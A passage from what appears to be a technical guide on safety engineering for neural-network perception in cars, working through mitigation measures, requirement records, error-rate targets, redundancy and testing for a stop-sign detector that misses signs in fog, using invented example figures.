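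Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see how much work each method creates. Acting on every product of 100 or more would have required 5,141 actions, compared with 3,199 for acting only on High ratings. The old product rule would have missed 249 of the failures rated High and included 625 rated Low, so the two methods select different failures. The counts are a poor guide to any actual company, though, because the simulated scores were spread evenly over the scale and real scores aren't.

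A failure rated Low can still be deadly. In Barsalou's matrix, a severity of 10 with an occurrence of 1 is Low whatever the detection score, and so is a severity of 10 with an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 4. A team that underestimates occurrence can therefore put a deadly failure at the bottom of the list. This mistake is easy to make with machine learning. In the previous section's invented test, the 20 signs that the detector missed in fog were about one in 900 of all 18,200 signs, but one in ten of the signs in fog. It seems safer to score the failure for the condition in which it occurs, and to write down which rate the score refers to.

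The detection score covers what engineers find before release, so a monitor that acts while the car is driving should not count toward it. The 2019 handbook has a supplement for monitoring and system response. In SAE's version of the supplement, engineers rate how often a failure occurs and how well the monitoring works. A monitor that checks the stop-sign detector against a map should be rated in this supplement.

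Teams can't copy their ratings from published tables. Pavlitska and colleagues rate failure on unseen objects as a high risk, to reduce with more varied data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. They rate slow output as a low risk, to accept and monitor. That rating would be hasty for stop sign detection, because a report that arrives after the car should have begun to brake is little better than no report. Accepting a risk doesn't lower its rating, because a correction to the handbook, AIAG (2020), states that the risk and the Action Priority stay the same if the team takes no action.

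### Remove the hazard, protect against it, warn about it

ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, has the same order of preference as IEC 61508: safe design first, then protection, then information for users. This order favors measures that depend on less going right later. A machine without a blade can't cut anyone. A guard over the blade works as long as it stays in place, and a warning works only if somebody reads it, understands it and has time to react.

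The guide's term for all this is "risk reduction". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "risk mitigation" in the same sense and deliberately excludes transferring or accepting a risk, since neither reduces harm. So a car maker that buys insurance against claims from missed stop signs has not taken a measure in this sense.

The order is harder to apply to a neural network than to a blade. Retraining only makes misses rarer, although as a design change it would seem to be the preferred option. The hazard goes away only if the car never needs to recognise a stop sign, for instance because it drives itself only on motorways. A second sensor or a map check counts as protection. Information is of little use in a car without a driver. Where a person can take over, the warning "may miss stop signs in fog" helps only if that person notices that the car has missed a sign, which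 is hardest to see in fog.

A measure's place in the order also doesn't determine how well it works. A good map may prevent more accidents than a mediocre round of retraining. The order is best read as requiring a team that relies on protection or warnings to explain in writing why it could not fix the design.

### What the catalogues offer

Several groups have tried to list the measures that suit each weakness of a neural network. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car supplier Bosch set out nine causes of trouble and ten approaches to them. For training data that doesn't match the real world, for example, they list a justified data collection plan, reliable confidence values, testing, close analysis of test results and labelling guidelines. They acknowledge that the approaches differ widely in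 maturity, and they leave open when a cause has been dealt with sufficiently.

Testing, tools that explain a network's output, and rules for keeping test data apart from training data are among the ten approaches, but they only help engineers find or measure errors and don't improve the detector itself. A record that lists only "testing" against missed signs therefore still needs a countermeasure that makes the detector miss fewer of them.

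*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) arranges measures by stage of development: choice of network, data preparation, training, and processing after training. It leaves matching each weakness to a suitable measure for future work, although this is what an engineer with a confirmed cause needs most.

Bosch's later catalogue, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), expands the nine causes to fourteen but no longer lists measures. It explains that causes stay much the same from one project to the next, so a list of them is reusable. A measure usually depends on a particular system and task, and engineers have to adapt it before they use it elsewhere. This seems right, and it suggests using the catalogues to prompt ideas rather than to pick ready-made measures.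 Grouping measures by what they change also helps, because each group misses different problems.

### Changing the data

Data measures include collecting new images, making artificial ones, correcting labels and changing the proportions of a dataset. They address causes in the training data, such as missing conditions, rare objects and wrong labels.

A data requirement meant to fix misses in fog has to specify how many foggy stop signs the dataset needs. Hawkins asks for an equal number of samples of every type of road sign, and for samples of every combination of weather, light and damage that can occur. His developers reduced the number of speed-limit signs, which were plentiful, and merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class. But a dataset with equal numbers of every sign can still contain almost no fog, and a single foggy image could satisfy the requirement that a combination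 be represented.

It should also state how many separate drives they come from, because one drive through a foggy village can yield thousands of nearly identical images. Willers and colleagues advise against splitting such a sequence between training and test data, and suggest recording the test data on different days and in different places. They also want the collection plan to allow for sensor ageing and small differences in how the factory mounts the camera.

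Artificial fog images are easier to get than images of real fog. Hawkins's developers used a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checked random samples of the generated images for realism. But Willers and colleagues point out that images that look real to a person may still differ from camera images in ways that matter to a network. Artificial images are a reasonable supplement, but only tests with real fog can show that they helped.

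No amount of data can restore a sign's lost contrast or prepare the model for a type of sign that doesn't exist yet. Data measures also cost money for driving and labelling, and Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for rare cases may change how the model handles all the others. The team therefore has to test the whole detector again, not only its performance in fog.

### Changing the training or the model

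Sometimes the training data contains the relevant images, but the model learns too little from them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Standard losses count every mistake of the same kind equally, but some are more dangerous than others. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give dangerous mistakes more weight in the loss, or show the model the relevant images more often, which has a similar effect.

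They can also choose a different network. Most detectors process one image at a time. Sämann and colleagues suggest networks that use the sequence of a video, which are more likely to detect a sign that is faintly visible in several frames. Another option is an ensemble, in which several networks vote. This helps against mistakes peculiar to one network, but five networks trained on the same 52,000 images, too few of which show fog, will probably miss many of the same signs.

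Changing the model can't recover information that the camera failed to record, and it can make up for missing data only up to a point. It also uses computing power, which is scarce in a car. Sämann and colleagues count inefficiency as a weakness in its own right, because a network that uses too much of the hardware leaves less capacity for redundant systems.

Published techniques in this family deserve some suspicion. For example, an attacker can place stickers on a sign to make a network misread it. Willers and colleagues list several defences against deliberate attacks that gave good results at first but failed soon after publication, when other researchers tried to break them. Adversarial training, which trains the model on manipulated images, has held up to some degree. But according to Abrecht and colleagues, it can make the model worse on ordinary images or less robust to some other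 kinds of disturbance. A team that adopts it against stickers may therefore need to recheck the model's results in fog.

### Adding something around the model

Architecture measures leave the model as it is and catch its errors elsewhere in the car. They include second sensors, maps, checks on whether an output is physically plausible, and trackers, which retain objects from earlier frames. These measures can work even when nobody knows the cause of an error, or when the cause is inherent in neural networks and can't be removed.

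Each measure works only against certain patterns of error. A tracker bridges short gaps, so it helps when a detector misses an object intermittently. In a scenario with a stopped car ahead, described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tracker also can't help with a stop sign that the detector never found, which is the more likely problem in fog.

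Burton concludes more generally from this difference that some errors, including missed objects, may have no effective operation measure, so development measures have to do more to reduce them. False reports are easier to catch because a plausibility check can reject a detected pedestrian who is four metres tall or who appears out of nowhere, whereas a missed pedestrian leaves no detection to check. Burton therefore suggests tuning a model to miss fewer objects, even if this adds some false reports, which a filter can remove later.

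He writes that such measures "may" not exist, but his table of errors lists a comparison with other sensors for missed pedestrians. Whether this works depends on the object. Radar works well in fog and can show that something is standing in the road, but it can't read a sign, so the comparison would do very little for the stop-sign detector. Another option is to monitor the conditions instead of the output. The car can't detect that it has missed a sign, but it may be able to detect the fog and treat "no sign reported" as less trustworthy than on a clear day.

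Extra components cost money, add weight, use computing time and introduce new failures. A map, for example, needs constant updating, and an outdated one can make the car stop for a sign that workers have removed.

### Limiting what the car does

The last family of measures restricts operation through lower speeds, fewer routes, or no driving in certain weather. These restrictions can address causes that no other measure can, including the physical limits of a camera. Burton treats them as measures outside the AI system and notes that they allow a less strict requirement for the model. If the car drives slowly in fog, the detector doesn't have to detect signs from as far away.

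A limit is useful only if the car can detect when it applies. Fog is fairly easy to detect, but unfamiliar sign designs are not, because a car that could recognise them as unfamiliar would already have solved most of the problem. Limits also do not prevent errors that occur in all conditions. They reduce availability and can create new dangers, since a car that crawls along a country road in fog may be hit from behind.

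Limits on operation are also the quickest measures to introduce. An operator can ban driving in fog within a day, while new data and retraining may take months. So a team may introduce measures in the reverse of Guide 51's order of preference. This is fine as long as the team doesn't use the temporary ban as a reason to cancel the retraining.

### Four measures for the fog

Suppose the detector missed 20 of 200 stop signs in fog, and experiments traced 16 of the misses to the shortage of foggy images and the other four to fog so dense that people couldn't find the sign in the image either. All counts here are invented.

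| Measure | What it can fix | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More foggy images | Up to 16 of the 20 misses | Signs with no contrast left | Collection, labelling, testing the whole detector again |
| Check against a map of known signs | Misses of any cause, if the map has the sign | New and temporary signs | Keeping the map up to date, stops at removed signs |
| Lower speed in fog | Signs the detector finds too late; also makes a crash less severe | Signs it doesn't find at any distance | Slower trips, risk of being hit from behind |
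| No operation in fog | All 20 misses | Fog that forms during a trip | No service on foggy days |

None of the first three measures would be enough alone, but they work well together. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road needs about 54 metres to stop, according to the formula in the previous section. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a sign 54 metres away keeps only about 4% of its contrast, so better training is unlikely to help much at that distance. At 30 kilometres per hour the car needs only 23 metres, so it can still stop in time if it recognises the sign at 25 metres, where the sign keeps 22% of its contrast and new training data can make a difference.

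At 30 kilometres per hour, however, the margin is thin. If the detector first finds the sign at 25 metres, the car has two metres to spare, which it covers in about a quarter of a second. That leaves little time to confirm the detection in further frames. At 25 kilometres per hour, the stopping distance falls to 17 metres and the car has more than a second.

The map is a good addition because its gaps have little to do with contrast. It can supply a permanent sign even when the sign is completely invisible, but it can't supply a new one.

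A complete ban is the safest of the four and the easiest to defend. Only about 1% of the signs in the example stood in fog, so the loss would be small on average, but a taxi service in a river valley could go several days in November without a trip. A ban also doesn't settle what the car does if fog forms during a trip. The car has to reach a place where it can stop, and it may need to recognise stop signs in fog on the way.

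A sensible plan might be to stop operation in the densest fog, limit the top speed according to visibility in lighter fog, use the map throughout, and collect foggy images so that the manufacturer can relax the restrictions later. Costs differ too much between manufacturers for one plan to suit them all, but any manufacturer should be able to say which of the 20 misses each measure is meant to prevent.

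### Writing the measure down

The team needs a record to turn the intention to "add foggy images" into a measure that somebody can carry out and check. The example below is invented, except for Hawkins's requirement. It covers only fog with a visibility of 100 metres or more, where a sign keeps enough contrast for training to help.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Error | The detector doesn't report a stop sign on the car's path |
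| Triggering condition | Fog, visibility 100 to 200 metres |
| Cause | The data specification sets no minimum number of stop signs in fog |
| Evidence for the cause | 2,000 extra foggy images reduced the misses; 2,000 extra clear images did not |
| Measure | Collect and label foggy scenes from real drives, then retrain |
| Requirement | The training set shall contain at least 3,000 stop signs in fog, from at least 60 drives on different days |
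| Traces to | Hawkins's requirement that a mean average precision of 0.90 hold in fog |
| Metric | Share of stop signs in fog that the detector fails to report before the car has to brake |
| Target | At most 2%, with no increase in false reports or in misses in clear weather |
| Evidence of effect | Open; test on foggy drives that the developers have not used |
| Owner and deadline | Head of data collection, 31 March |
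| Review if | The camera changes, the cars enter a country with different signs, someone retrains the model, or misses in fog on the road exceed 2% |

The requirement and the metric are separate so that the team can distinguish a measure that was carried out properly but didn't work from one that nobody carried out. For example, the head of data collection can meet the requirement by delivering 3,000 examples of signs in fog, but the misses may not decrease. The 2% is a placeholder, because the target has to follow from the acceptance criterion for the whole car.

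The entry for evidence stays open until the tests are done. FMEA has a similar rule. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a brochure that the German car industry's quality centre, VDA QMC, wrote shortly before the 2019 handbook came out, describes an optimisation step that includes assigning responsibilities and deadlines and confirming that the actions were effective. Engineers score the failure again only after they have completed the action.

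Tracing means that a reader can follow the links in both directions. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires each detailed safety requirement for the AI system to trace either to a source, such as the car's safety requirements for the system, or to the possible causes of an insufficiency and its triggering conditions. Dataset requirements must in turn be traceable to the AI safety requirements. The record above meets both requirements. An engineer who later wants to drop the foggy images to shorten the training can look up the requirement and see which error they were meant to prevent.

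Problems found on the road can also lead to new records. Abbaspour and colleagues list insufficiencies that engineers identify during operation among the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for AI safety requirements. For example, a cluster of missed signs in a region with blue-tinted fog lamps would justify a new record rather than a note on an old one.

The four misses in dense fog need their own record, with a different cause (the camera's limits), a different measure (the speed limit or the ban) and a different owner, because the head of data collection can't change how fast the car drives.

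### How plausible measures fail

The most common mistake is probably to treat the symptom. A developer who learns that the detector misses signs in fog may add the 20 missed images to the training set. The detector will then find those 20 signs, and perhaps no others. Acting on the error alone also isn't enough because, as Abrecht and colleagues explain, very different conditions can produce the same error and call for different measures. A detector can miss a stop sign because of fog, because of a sticker on it, or because that design was missing from the training data. Lowering the confidence cut-off might recover some signs in all three cases, but it wouldn't remove any of the causes.

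Another mistake is to choose a generic measure. "Data augmentation", "sensor fusion" and "monitoring" appear in most catalogues and could be listed against almost any error. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models built into cars. It reviews the methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests for value alignment, which means making a model act in line with human intentions, and notes that the document covers the subject in only a few short sections. It judges the existing solutions incomplete for language models and says one of them is untested in safety-critical fields and needs testing in context. A team that simply copied these methods into its records would gain little protection. A quick check is to read the measure on its own. If nobody can tell which error it is meant to address, it is too general.

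Teams also count the same measure twice, which can make their estimates badly wrong. Suppose a test shows that 50 of 1,000 stop signs in fog are missing from the car's database of surrounding objects. The team knows that its map makes up for 80% of the detector's misses, and concludes that only 10 will be missing. But the database already includes the signs from the map. The detector missed 250 signs and the map supplied 200 of them, leaving the 50 found in the test. The true figure is five times the team's estimate. Teams make the same mistake when they relax the requirement for the detector because the car drives slowly in fog, and then list the low speed again as an extra safeguard. To avoid this, teams should record which measures were active when they measured each rate.

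Finally, a measure can lower one error and raise another. Hawkins's developers removed speed-limit signs to balance their dataset, which could make the detector worse at reading speed limits. The side effect can be more dangerous when a car uses a map. Hawkins mentions that a car may use its GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is, which can add a sign that the camera missed. An engineer troubled by false alarms might also discard any reported stop sign that isn't on the map. False alarms would fall sharply, but the car would be less likely to stop at a temporary sign beside roadworks, even if the camera recognised it correctly, because the map wouldn't include it.

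## Working out how well a measure must perform

Engineers need to justify a target such as "at most 2% of stop signs missed in fog." They do this by starting from the limit for the whole system and calculating how much of it they can allow for fog.

### A target for fog

Suppose a manufacturer decides that its detector may miss at most 0.2% of all the stop signs that its cars pass (an invented limit, like the other figures in this example). The detector misses 10% of signs in fog and 0.11% of all others, as in the earlier test. About 1% of the signs in that test stood in fog, but these cars will drive in a river valley where the manufacturer expects 5%. The overall miss rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

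0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.11% = 0.5% + 0.1045% ≈ 0.6%

This is three times the limit, and fog accounts for more than four-fifths of it. If the detector stays as it is outside fog, the misses there use up 0.1045 of the permitted 0.2 percentage points and leave 0.0955 for fog. Only one sign in twenty stands in fog, so the miss rate among those signs can be twenty times as high:

0.0955% ÷ 0.05 ≈ 1.9%

The measures against fog therefore have to remove about 81% of the misses that now occur in it.

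The same calculation works for any number of conditions. If w is the share of signs that the cars pass in a condition, m the miss rate in that condition and L the overall limit, then

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≤ L

and the target for one condition c is

m_c ≤ (L − the sum of w × m over all other conditions) ÷ w_c

This applies the law of total probability. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* cites work by Salay and colleagues that splits the error rate of a perception system in the same way. The conditions must cover every case and not overlap. If a team lists "fog" and "half-light" as separate conditions, it counts every sign in a foggy dawn twice.

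Sometimes the formula gives a negative number. If the detector missed 0.25% of signs outside fog, those misses alone would exceed the limit, and even perfect detection in fog would not be enough. The team would have to improve detection in the other conditions first.

A limit on the average also allows a higher error rate in rarer conditions. If only 0.5% of signs stood in fog, the detector could miss 18% of them and still meet the overall limit, leaving people who cross the road in fog less protected. It seems sensible to add a maximum error rate for each condition, however rare. Hawkins similarly requires the same mean average precision in every kind of weather, and *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* assumes that a performance target applies under every condition in which the car is meant to drive.

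### Where the overall limit comes from

The 0.2% should itself follow from the amount of harm that the manufacturer considers acceptable. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They start from a comparison with people: the system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, with a safety margin on top. Each dangerous situation then gets a share of this total. For a brief situation that calls for a reaction, they calculate

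injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision after a wrong reaction) × P(injury in a collision)

Engineers can estimate most of the factors from fleet data, simulations and accident statistics. They can then insert the permitted number of injuries and solve for the probability of a wrong reaction.

In one of their examples, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car suddenly faces the obstacle. This happens once in 50 hours of operation. Without a reaction the car always crashes, and one crash in ten is fatal. If the engineers allow one fatal crash of this kind in a billion hours, the probability of a wrong reaction may be at most

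10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their numbers for clarity, at some cost in realism. Still, the result is 4,000 times as strict as the 0.2% for stop signs. Part of the difference is justified, because a car that runs a stop sign often finds the junction empty. But a real limit for a driverless car would probably be far below 0.2%, which mainly keeps the arithmetic simple.

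Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for leaving out this step. They write that it assumes somebody has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the limit for the vehicle into error rates or similar figures for the AI component. They argue that those two standards don't make this possible for cars at automation level 3 and above. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to correct every error they find, but a perception system will always fail occasionally. ISO 21448 recommends breaking the limit down but is vague about how to do it.

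At lower levels, where a driver supervises the car, the problem is smaller. Their example is a lane-keeping system that limits its own steering force so that the driver can easily correct it. Such a system might be allowed one failure in 1,000 hours, and test drives can check that directly.

The critics are promoting their own framework as the remedy, but ISO's description of the document's scope supports their criticism, because it leaves vehicle-level analysis to the other two standards. Hawkins's guide has the same gap, with no explanation of where a manufacturer would get its permissible number of missed stop signs. A team could follow every clause of ISO/PAS 8800 and still work towards an error rate that nobody has connected to injuries.

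### Burton's inequality

A system usually needs several measures to stay within its limit, and each needs its own target. Burton expresses the relationship between these targets as a condition on every property k of the model that matters for safety, such as its detection of signs in fog or in glare:

(Eₖ ≥ VTₖ and OTₖ ≥ DCₖ, for every k from 1 to n) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

Eₖ is the test result for a property, measured on a sample of inputs, and VTₖ is its validation target. OTₖ is the share of the corresponding errors that the operation measures catch, and DCₖ is the diagnostic coverage they must reach. On the right, λ is the failure rate of the whole system and AC is the acceptance criterion. Burton states the criterion as a minimum success rate, so a limit of 0.2% misses becomes an AC of 99.8%.

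In words, if the model meets its target for every property, and the operation measures catch enough of each kind of remaining error, engineers may infer that the system as a whole is good enough. The arrow stands for an inference from evidence, not a proof, because tests cover only samples and a property nobody thought of has no target. Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" and wants engineers to choose evidence that makes it as small as possible.

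The inequality leaves open how to divide the work between the model and the operation measures. For the stop sign, the share of signs still missing after a map check is

remaining misses = detector's miss rate × (1 − coverage of the map)

and this may be at most 1.9% in fog. The better the map, the more the detector may miss:

| Coverage of the map in fog | Highest permissible miss rate of the detector in fog |
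|---|---|
| 0% (no map) | 1.9% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 19% |

With a coverage of 80%, as in the earlier map example, the present detector would narrowly fail, because 20% of its 10% miss rate is 2.0%. But all of these figures are far too uncertain for a tenth of a percentage point to matter. The table also assumes that the map catches no misses outside fog, where the team hasn't measured its coverage. If the map caught 80% of the misses there too, the overall rate would drop to about 0.12%, well within the limit.

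Coverage can also change when the model changes. For example, a tracker that bridges short gaps in detection might catch 80 of every 100 misses. The developers then retrain the model, which removes 70 of the 100 misses, all of them short gaps. A team that still assumes 80% coverage expects only 6 of the remaining 30 misses to get through. But 20 get through, as many as before, because the tracker was already catching the 70 that retraining removed. Its coverage has fallen from 80% to 33%. Burton makes the underlying point that a filter handles scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones. A required coverage should therefore refer to the errors of the model that will go into the car.

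### Why 90% and 90% rarely make 99%

Suppose a car has two safeguards against missed signs: a second camera, and a program that re-examines the last few seconds of video. Each catches 90% of the signs that the detector misses. It is tempting to multiply the failure rates, 10% × 10% = 1%, and claim a combined coverage of 99%. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently of each other. The general formula is

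P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

where the last term is the probability that B fails on a sign that A has already failed to catch. Out of 1,000 missed signs, A lets 100 through, and the combined coverage depends entirely on how B does with those 100:

| Of A's 100 failures, B also fails on | Both fail on | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% |

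In every row, B fails on 100 of the 1,000 signs, so its own coverage is always 90%. Engineers who test the two safeguards separately can't tell which row describes their system.

Fog is a good example of how failures come to overlap. Say nine in ten of the missed signs stand in light fog, where each safeguard fails 1% of the time, and the rest stand in dense fog, where each fails 91% of the time. Each then fails 10% of the time on average. Even if the two fail independently within each kind of fog, the probability that both fail is

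0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

and the combined coverage is just under 92%. The second safeguard has added less than two percentage points.

When failures are very rare, even a weak correlation between them makes joint failure much more likely. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examines redundant neural networks without assuming that they fail independently. If two networks each fail with probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, they fail together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Two networks that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million cases if their failures were independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about one in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

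Assuming that components fail independently is attractive because it greatly reduces the testing needed. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and laser scanner) detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. To allow for the small sample, the researchers add one failure to each count and two encounters to the total, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the combined system as a whole would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure.

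The saving disappears if the sensors share a weakness. If some condition blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the system would fail about ten times as often as calculated. A test with 1,000 encounters would also have a 90% chance of including no such case.

Werling and colleagues list several shared weaknesses. Radar and laser scanners can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. A car may be designed to brake to a halt if it loses control of its steering on a slippery road, but the slippery road also lengthens its braking distance. Werling and colleagues represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which factors influence which, with probabilities attached. They also estimate each sensor's performance separately for each dangerous situation. For the two safeguards against missed signs, a simpler precaution is to set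 B's target for the foggy signs that A fails to catch.

### A limit on misses per image

Dependence also matters when one camera takes many images of the same sign. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives a limit on misses per image for an aircraft system meant to warn pilots who are taxiing towards an area marked with a "No Entry" sign. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each image, and a simple rule checks whether the network has found it in enough images.

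The derivation starts from an earlier safety assessment of the system by Dmitriev and colleagues. They classed a failed warning as "minor", because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and allowed one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. They used this limit to allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight to signs that the machine-learning component misses. An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so Pai halves that figure and takes 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the highest permissible probability of failing to confirm a sign.

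The system has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number follows from the aircraft's top taxiing speed of 30 knots, its braking power, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives

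P(sign not confirmed) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

A network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten, and the system would still confirm all but one sign in 20,000. By the same formula, requiring only 5 detections to confirm a sign would allow about 17% misses per image, while requiring 7 would allow about 8%. Requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely, though. Pai leaves false warnings for later work and acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without accounting for them.

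He also assumes that the camera works and is correctly mounted, that no data gets lost or altered on the way to the network, that nothing else in view resembles the sign, and that the probability of a miss stays constant over time.

The most doubtful assumption is independence. Successive images show the same sign in the same light from almost the same place, so a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Pai acknowledges that successive images aren't independent, but argues that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, because random failures lie somewhere between perfect behaviour and constant failure. He also says that he uses the formula only to set the requirements. Engineers would have to verify them, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, with real image sequences.

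The argument from construction isn't convincing. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in bad conditions, where the network misses the sign in 60% of images, and it misses the sign in 9.5% of images in all other approaches. The average is 10%, so the network meets the per-image limit. But in bad conditions the system fails to confirm two thirds of signs, which makes the overall failure rate about 0.67%, or 33 times the objective.

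The other defence is much stronger, because a test of whole approaches would reveal such a network if it included enough approaches in bad conditions. The limit per image is best used as a guide for developers, who can check it early, while the evidence for safety has to come from the limit per sign. Checking even the limit per image takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent samples to estimate the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with a one in 1,000 chance of being further off. Images from the same approach aren't independent, so twelve of them don't count as twelve samples.

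### Precise targets from uncertain figures

Under ISO 21448, according to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), engineers have to estimate how likely the hazards from each weakness and triggering condition are, so that they can compare the risk with the acceptance criteria. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard permits qualitative criteria but strongly promotes quantitative ones. Once a manufacturer limits the probability of harm per hour, it has to quantify, or at least estimate, everything that contributes to that probability.

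One of the things to estimate is how often each condition occurs, and nobody knows this exactly. Burton writes that engineers can never perfectly describe the distribution of situations that a self-driving car will meet, so any failure rate they calculate is an approximation. The fog target is very sensitive to this problem:

| Share of signs that stand in fog | Target for the miss rate in fog |
|---|---|
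| 1% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 1.0% |

If 1% of signs are seen in fog, the present detector almost meets its target. If 10% are, it misses ten times as many signs in fog as the target allows. The miss rate outside fog is also uncertain, because it rests on only 20 misses in 18,000 signs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 0.17%, and across that range the target (at a 5% share) falls from 2.7% to 0.7%. A reader who sees only "1.9%" in a requirements document could mistake it for a measurement, although much of the figure depends on a guess about how common fog is.

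The best reply to this objection is that a team makes the guess whether or not anyone writes it down. A team that calls 2% "good enough" without a calculation has still assumed something about how common fog is, and a reviewer can't challenge an assumption that isn't written down. Werling and colleagues find that even approximate figures often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgements.

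In their blocked-lane example, a simulation estimated 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour from this one situation, over seven times their illustrative figure for human drivers in all situations combined. It also showed that the car's speed caused most of the risk and that more accurate braking would hardly help. They rejected a lower top speed because it would have made the system unavailable too often. Instead they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The decision would have been the same if the estimate had been wrong by a factor of two or three, so a target used only for such decisions doesn't need to be precise.

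Engineers can also choose their figures cautiously. Werling and colleagues found one report in ten years of a tree falling onto a German motorway, but assumed one every five years in their calculation. For the stop sign, a cautious team might assume that 10% of signs are in fog and that the detector misses 0.17% of the others, which lowers the target from 1.9% to about 0.5%.

Cautious assumptions can also cause problems. Several pessimistic assumptions together can produce a target that no detector could meet, and the team may then ignore it. Werling and colleagues point out that conservative assumptions don't always lead to conservative results. For example, a team that assumes very poor detection may lower the confidence cut-off so far that the car brakes for signs that aren't there.

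They advise starting with cautious assumptions, finding out which ones affect the result most, and replacing those with data. In the fog example, a good first assumption to replace would be the share of signs that stand in fog, which the manufacturer can estimate from weather records and a map before training any new models.

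## Testing measures applied during development

A retrained detector will almost always find some stop signs that the old one missed, because any retraining changes a neural network's output on difficult images. Finding those signs is therefore weak evidence that new data, retraining or a different model has dealt with the error. Engineers need to see a lower error rate on signs that the developers haven't used, and they need to know what got worse.

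### What to settle before the test

The team should write down the metric, the target and the confidence cut-off before anyone runs the new model on the test images. In the fog example, the team has already recorded the metric, and the target is a miss rate of at most 1.9%. If the cut-off isn't fixed in advance, an engineer who sees a disappointing result can lower it until the miss rate meets the target, and might not report the extra false alarms. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires every test case for an AI component to include pass/fail criteria.

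The team also needs images that were not used in development. Hawkins's developers train on one dataset, compare candidate models on a second (20% of the images of each class), and keep a third dataset to verify the chosen model. People not involved in development assemble the verification data, adding extra images from the extremes of each condition and combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

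Such images are good at exposing weaknesses, but they distort the miss rate because they are more common in the test than on the road. To estimate the rate, the team needs a set in which light and dense fog occur about as often as in real driving. The simplest solution is probably to keep the hard cases in their own set and report those results separately.

### Comparing the old and new models

Suppose the team retrains the detector with more foggy images, then runs the old and new models on the same 200 stop signs in fog (all counts in this example are invented). The misses fall from 20 to 8:

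| | New model finds the sign | New model misses the sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model finds the sign | 177 | 3 | 180 |
| Old model misses the sign | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

Retraining fixed 15 of the old model's 20 misses but caused 3 new ones (regressions). If the team had tested only the 20 signs that the old model missed, it would have seen the fixes but not the regressions.

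Could this be luck? The two models agree on 182 signs, which therefore can't help to tell them apart. That leaves 18 signs on which the result changed. If neither model were better in fog, each change would be as likely to be a new miss as a repair, like the toss of a coin. The probability of 3 or fewer new misses among 18 changes is

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) ÷ 2¹⁸ = 988 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.0038

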